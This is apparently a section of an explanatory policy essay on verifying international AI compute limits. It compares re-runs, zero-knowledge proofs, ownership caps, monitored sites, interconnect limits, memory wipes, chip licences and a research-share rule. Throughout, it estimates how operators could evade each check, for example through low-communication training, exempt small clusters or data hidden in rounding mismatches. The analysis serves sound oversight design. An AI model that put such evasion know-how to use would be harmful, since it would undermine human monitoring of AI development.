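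One co-author gave rough numbers in an online discussion. An inspector could reproduce any answer from the fixed model and code, plus about 2 megabytes of input for a million tokens. A training run on a trillion tokens would need a million times as much input. An operator might try to disguise the run by cutting it into pieces as small as a customer's request, but each piece would need the current training state as input. For Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, that state is about 10–20 terabytes, up to ten million times the permitted 2 megabytes.

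Reuter and colleagues argue that even a training method designed to evade the test could not pass it at frontier scale. The large margins make this plausible, although an operator could reduce them by compressing the data it passes between pieces. The test works best for a per-run threshold. Experiments on small models need far less data and compute, so the margins would not apply to much of the research that a training-only budget is meant to limit.

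A re-run also has to match the original exactly, because small rounding differences would give a dishonest operator an excuse for a mismatch and a place to hide data. Statistical checks can limit how much data is hidden this way but can't rule it out. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact matches without changes to the serving software. Most settings that affect rounding stay fixed while a model is in use, but the number of requests that the chips process together varies, so the operator would need to record it.

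### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator show that a computation satisfied a rule without revealing the private data behind it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains why this would be attractive in an agreement between the United States and China. The operator would run agreed code on its own data, and the inspector would see only the result and proof that the operator had used the right code and data. An operator could, for example, prove that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP while keeping the model's design secret, though the inspector would still learn that the run existed.

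The main difficulty is how long the proofs take to produce. In 2026, one researcher found that proving a single token had come from a particular model took more than a million times as long as generating the token. The test used tiny models and short inputs, and it hid only the models' weights, not their design. Proving a simplified version of the model that used whole numbers was about ten times faster, but its answers differed slightly from the real model's. That difference typically left room to hide about 0.3 bits of data in each token.

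The researcher argued that proofs could be practical even if proving a token took a million times as much compute as generating it, as long as the inspector asked for proofs of randomly chosen tokens. A data centre that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove one token in every billion. An operator could then expect to produce roughly a billion false tokens before being caught. The researcher first thought this would hide only a few gigabytes of data.

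One of Plan A's authors replied that sampling might make the overhead acceptable, but passed on a warning from specialists that a proof has to cover every earlier token in the conversation. With 10,000 earlier tokens, this would multiply the overhead by another 10,000, although the specialists knew of solutions in development. The author also said that programming errors in existing proof systems had let false statements pass.

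The researcher answered that the operator could publish hashes of its intermediate results, so that each proof would cover only one step. But each false step could then carry about 30 kilobytes of hidden data, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes. The researcher still considered this tolerable. Thirty terabytes is enough to move the training state of a model like Kimi K3 only once or twice, and a training run split into small pieces would need to move it many times.

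*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts proof time from minutes to milliseconds by accepting a weaker guarantee. The method can detect that a company answered with a substantially different model from the one it declared, which could help an inspector check claims about serving. It assumes that the declared model was trained correctly, so it offers no proof about training.

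*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, argues that proofs can be practical for training itself. Its design would add 2–10% to the developer's costs, or $2–10 million for a run costing $100 million. The paper disputes an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and model design. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and network taps record the traffic between servers. When an inspector challenges a step, the developer repeats it and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the hashes.

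Most of the 2–10% comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable, and the figure excludes generating the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working demonstration to take about three years, compared with six to ten for specially designed chips. They have not tested the design at frontier scale, and they list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include many of the largest current models.

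### Making research public instead

The default version of the AI Futures Project's Plan A would remove much of the need for secrecy by requiring developers to make their research ideas public. Inspectors could then read the code they were trying to classify, and a leak from the analysis computers would reveal little that competitors did not already know. The project's staff also worry that restrictions on sharing research would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and developers' safety arguments.

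Companies have reason to object to publication, since a developer whose competitors can copy its results for free has less reason to pay for research. Governments that want to slow AI research might welcome that effect, but they would need the companies' cooperation or a law strong enough to compel it. States also have their own secrets, including military uses of AI. Publication would inform every country, including those that had not accepted any limit.

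One critic of Plan A objected that public research could undermine compute limits. If someone published a much more efficient training method, people with modest hardware could use it without being seen by inspectors in large data centres. The critic proposed restricting publication and placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant in the discussion replied that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret. Plan A would also try to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but any that appeared would make an unregistered cluster more valuable.

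Under a training-only budget, customers such as hospitals and law firms would still need their data kept confidential, even if the developer published all its research. Inspectors would therefore still need on-site analysis, re-runs on the operator's hardware or zero-knowledge proofs to check the share of compute used for customers.

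## Rules that need less than full accounting

Checking what share of an organisation's compute went to customers is difficult because the inspector has to learn what each job was for. Governments could avoid some of that work with a different rule, for example by limiting how many chips an organisation may hold or slowing the links between chips until large training runs become impractical. Enforcing such rules takes less information than enforcing an organisation-wide budget, but they leave other ways to cheat, and some restrict work that a budget would allow.

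### Caps on ownership

An ownership cap can be enforced without measuring use. Baker and colleagues point out that declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters are enough, so the operator needs no meters or job records.

To set the cap, a government has to guess how efficiently organisations will use their chips. If it wants nobody to perform more than 10^27 FLOP a year, it should assume a high utilisation, such as 50%:

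10^27 ÷ (10^15 × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 63,000 H100s

Under the cap, a company that achieves only 30% utilisation could perform just 6 × 10^26 FLOP, 40% less than a budget would have allowed. A company that moved its work to the faster 8-bit precision could exceed 10^27 operations without buying more chips.

An ownership cap is also a poor way to stop individual large runs. At 40% utilisation, 63,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 46 days. The cap would have to be about 8,000 H100s to stop a company from completing such a run within a year, and two companies below the cap could still combine their chips.

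The main weakness of a cap on the chips an organisation owns is that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so the cap would restrict Microsoft and Amazon but not the developers who use their chips. Capping rented and owned capacity together would fix this, but inspectors would then need rental contracts with dates, which is still much less information than a record of use. Small errors in the inventory do little harm, because missing 1% of a company's chips lets it exceed the cap by only about 1%.

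### Monitored sites and the small-cluster exemption

Governments could also reduce the number of places that inspectors have to watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's 2025 draft, would gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) together outside those centres. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without either.

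At 1 kW per H100-equivalent and 60 MW per site, the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would fit into about 340 data centres, so inspectors would no longer have to visit thousands of small ones. If they found 200 H100s in a warehouse, they would not have to work out what the chips had computed, because keeping them there would already be a breach.

The number of staff would fall less than the number of sites, because the draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night at 340 sites would take about 1,700 people.

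The weak point is the exemption for small clusters. At 40% utilisation, an exempt cluster can perform this much computation in a year:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Several exempt clusters could work on one model. Ignoring the compute they would waste by training over slow connections, an operator would need:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Exempt clusters working for a year | H100s | Cost of the clusters |
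|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 5 | 80 | $2.5 million |
| 10^25 | about 50 | 800 | $25 million |
| 10^26 | about 500 | 8,000 | $250 million |

The exemption is fairly safe against a run of 10^26 FLOP, because the operator would need 500 sites and would struggle to keep them and their technicians secret. It is much less safe against a run that breaches the agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which would need only five sites. A single cluster could reach that ceiling in about five years, or two and a half at 8-bit precision. It would pass 10^22 FLOP, above which operators must seek approval, in 18 days.

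How much this matters depends on what a developer can achieve with 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download these models, so a secret run slightly above the ceiling would probably produce a model no more capable than those already public. Better algorithms would change that, which is one reason the draft also restricts research. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find prohibited research, since researchers can develop an algorithm with few chips.

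One critic of the draft suggested raising the exemption to about 64 H100s, arguing that today's much larger training runs have not caused a catastrophe. The higher limit would exempt more university groups, but a single exempt cluster could then reach the 10^24 ceiling in about 15 months.

The same exemption would cause little trouble under a budget. Five hundred exempt clusters perform 0.8% as much computation as an organisation with a million H100s, well within a 5% margin. The inspector would only have to prevent a company from moving a large part of its work into exempt clusters.

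Once chips are in monitored sites, inspectors still need a way to monitor them. A 60 MW site holds about 60,000 H100s, which perform 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. A prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP is 0.13% of that, far too little to find by subtracting declared jobs from the total. Inspectors would have to detect the run directly or make the site unsuitable for it.

### Slow links between groups of chips

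Scher and Thiergart propose slow links between groups of chips. These hinder training more than serving, because training needs constant exchanges of updates, while separate copies of a model can serve users without communicating. The inspector checks cables and switches, and does not need a count of FLOP or a record of jobs.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that a group of chips training a model like DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, would exchange roughly 10^11 bytes per second with other groups, while a group of 72 chips using it to answer requests would need about 10^6.

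They then tested the idea on four A100s in two servers. Training sent 2–3 gigabytes per second between the servers, compared with about 10 kilobytes for text inference. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes. Video generation needed less because the chips spend so long computing each clip.

The main dispute is over training methods designed for slow connections. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one called DiLoCo, in which the servers exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. Traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the updates still came in bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second, which the monitor could easily distinguish from inference. An operator could avoid the bursts by sending each update slowly, but would then have to wait longer for it to arrive.

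The length of that wait can be estimated from Covenant-72B, whose participants compressed their updates 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. For a model with a trillion parameters, an update of 4 terabytes would shrink to about 27 gigabytes. If each group of chips holds one copy of the model and takes ten seconds per step, the results are:

| Limit on each group's link | Steps between updates | Computing time | Time to send the update | Slowdown |
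|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 30 | 5 minutes | 46 minutes | about 10 times |
| 1 MB per second | 30 | 5 minutes | 7.6 hours | about 90 times |
| 1 MB per second | 500 | 83 minutes | 7.6 hours | 6–7 times |

Scher and Thiergart aim for a slowdown of about 100 times. The tighter limit nearly achieves this with Covenant-72B's settings, but falls far short if an operator can combine the same compression with DiLoCo's long intervals. There is little evidence on how well a trillion-parameter model would learn with that combination. The table leaves out the time each group needs to receive the other groups' updates, which could be long in a data centre with thousands of groups.

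Even a hundredfold slowdown may be too little for the largest organisations. A million H100s slowed a hundredfold can still do as much training as 10,000 at full speed, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. But the organisation would have to stop serving customers for most of a year, and inspectors would almost certainly notice.

Slow links between groups of chips do not prevent training inside one group. One group of 128 H100s, Scher and Thiergart's example size, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 62 years. Link limits are therefore much better suited to a high per-run threshold than to MIRI's ceiling, and they would not stop most of the experiments that a training-only budget is meant to limit. Scher and Thiergart also mention groups of four chips, which would need about 20 years for 10^24 FLOP, but groups that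 small would also prevent the site from serving large models.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list other methods that may evade the limits. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the results, so most of the work is inference and needs little communication. LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, which makes the updates smaller. They leave both for later work.

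Their prototype took only a few weeks of engineers' time, but they call it "trivially spoofable" because it ran as software on the operator's own servers. Hardware could be much harder to spoof. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that, with a year's notice, engineers could securely remove the fast links or install devices that limit traffic to 100 kilobits per second.

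Operators also need to load models, and at 1 megabyte per second a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that restores the fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours, but an operator could also exchange training updates while the connection is fast. Sarbakysh and Moskvin instead suggest sending the model first to a server that the inspector trusts, which confirms that the weights are permitted before passing them on.

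### Memory wipes

Erasing the chips' memory at regular intervals would make slow training even harder. If the operator has to wipe a whole rack of servers and may reload only approved weights, a secret run loses its progress, which is stored in the changed weights, unless the operator can move those weights out and back through the slow link. For a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, that would take about 28 hours in each direction at 10 megabytes per second. A daily wipe would interrupt the transfer unless the operator could compress the changes.

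The inspector needs proof that the operator erased everything. Amodo Design, a hardware company working on verification equipment for Plan A, has tested one method, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes* on the company's blog. The inspector gives the operator random numbers to write to memory, then asks for them back. The operator can return them all only by filling the entire memory with them, which leaves no room for anything else. The inspector does not have to trust the operator's hardware, and Amodo wants the process to take minutes.

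In the first test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and appeared to leave more than 100 terabytes unwiped, according to an outside researcher who read the results. One of Plan A's authors replied that operators could keep solid-state drives outside the racks, which would avoid the unwiped storage and might reduce the time to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would take up 3% of a rack's working time at that speed, but would leave no time for work if each wipe took 24 hours.

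*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that an operator would also have to erase more than 99.99% of a rack's memory to be sure of removing saved weights. It rates memory wipes "maybe impractical", partly because firmware may hide some of the memory. *Fides*, an open-source project building a test version of Plan A's monitoring, reports that Amodo itself graded memory wipes as uncertain. Link limits are more mature, and governments should not yet rely on wipes to make up for the limits' weaknesses.

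### Licences that limit how long a chip can run

A licence built into the chip could enforce a limit directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything entering and leaving the chip. This processor could block certain computations, such as those above a compute threshold, unless the operator had a licence that was still valid. It could also block the chip if the operator failed to install new firmware every three months.

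A chip's licence could expire after a set amount of work instead of on a set date. A government might license an organisation's chips for a billion chip-hours for the year, and the chips would stop working once they had used that total. Inspectors could then enforce a limit on total use by adding up the licences the government had issued, without reading meters or job records.

A billion H100-hours could yield from 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% utilisation to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at 50%. A licence measured in FLOP would be more exact, but the second processor would have to count operations, which raises the same questions about precision and recomputation that an outside inspector would face. Neither kind of licence would show whether the chip had been training a model or serving customers.

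Petrie and colleagues are confident that engineers can build some version of the design, but they say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have weaker security and support only simpler rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expected specially designed chips to take six to ten years. The licences would not affect the millions of chips already in use unless operators fitted them with new cases and processors. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a separate inventory of old chips and measure their use another way.

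Whoever controls the licences could also shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any system that both checks compliance and enforces it, and suggest that several parties should have to approve each enforcement action. Petrie and colleagues' design would let a group of states control the rules. Shared control might make the chips more acceptable to rivals, but it could also let one member block a renewal.

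### A fixed share for research

Limiting the share of compute used for research would leave more room to serve customers than capping how much compute an organisation owns or uses in total. In their summary of the Kokotajlo interview, Rodriguez and Cox list the 80/20 split among the smaller steps that people working on policy could pursue now, before any international agreement. The wording is theirs, not Kokotajlo's.

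If half of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents did research, a 20% limit on research compute would reduce that number from 870,000 to 348,000. At 40% utilisation, those 348,000 could still perform about 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 44 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

A share also doesn't limit the total. If the company doubled its fleet, it could double its research. It could even increase its research allowance by giving away its service, because every four chips used to answer free requests would allow one more for research. Governments that want to limit the total would have to add a cap or a budget.

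Checking the share requires classifying jobs, as checking a training-only budget does. Estimating a 20% share to within one percentage point takes about 6,100 random samples.

Keeping customer workloads in separate buildings from research and training could replace much of this classification. Kokotajlo described this arrangement, which is part of Plan A, on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026. Some data centres would only serve customers, whose traffic would stay as private as it is today. Slow links between the chips would make training there "extremely inefficient". Research and training would take place in other data centres, and their work would be published.

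If 80% of a company's chips were in serving sites and 20% in research sites, an inspector could check the ratio by counting chips. But a lot of research consists of inference. Chips at a serving site could generate synthetic data, or the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs, without breaking a link limit, so inspectors would still need evidence about who received the output. One of Plan A's authors has also warned that a small hidden cluster could do the training while the serving sites produced the data. The cluster could then send new weights back to the serving sites through links fast enough for video.

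Serving sites of this kind are still at the planning stage. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes that pilot projects begin by converting an existing data centre so that it can only serve models. Such a pilot could measure how much the limits slow down serving models to ordinary customers, which the experiment on four A100s was too small to establish.

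### The rules compared

The table compares what each rule requires from inspectors and operators. The row for a per-run threshold assumes that inspectors sample memory snapshots:

| Rule | Chip count | Records of use | Job records | Main source of error | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run threshold | Every chip that could join a large run | None | Records of all training, of which inspectors test a few | Unlisted chips that one operator can combine | Details of a few sampled jobs, possibly including code and weights |
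| Total-use budget | Every chip, with its users and dates | Readings from all chips or a sample | Almost none | Meters and estimates of utilisation | Total compute |
| Training-only budget | Every chip, with its users and dates | Readings from all chips or a sample | A classification for every job | Research disguised as serving | Research compute, and evidence about customers' requests |
| Ownership cap | Every chip, including rented ones | None | None | Unlisted chips and hidden rentals | Computing capacity |
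| Monitored sites with MIRI's ceiling | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring of chips inside the sites | Training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Exempt clusters that train together | Locations, chip counts and approved runs |
| Link limits and memory wipes | Every chip, with its connections | Volume of traffic, and proof of each wipe | None | Training that needs little communication | Network layout and traffic volume |
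| Chip licences | Every chip, especially old ones without licence hardware | Licences issued | None for a total-use limit | Tampering, old chips and utilisation | Licensed chip-hours |
| 80/20 share | Every chip, with its users and dates | Total and research compute | A classification for every job, or separate sites | Research data produced by serving chips | The research share, and evidence about customers |
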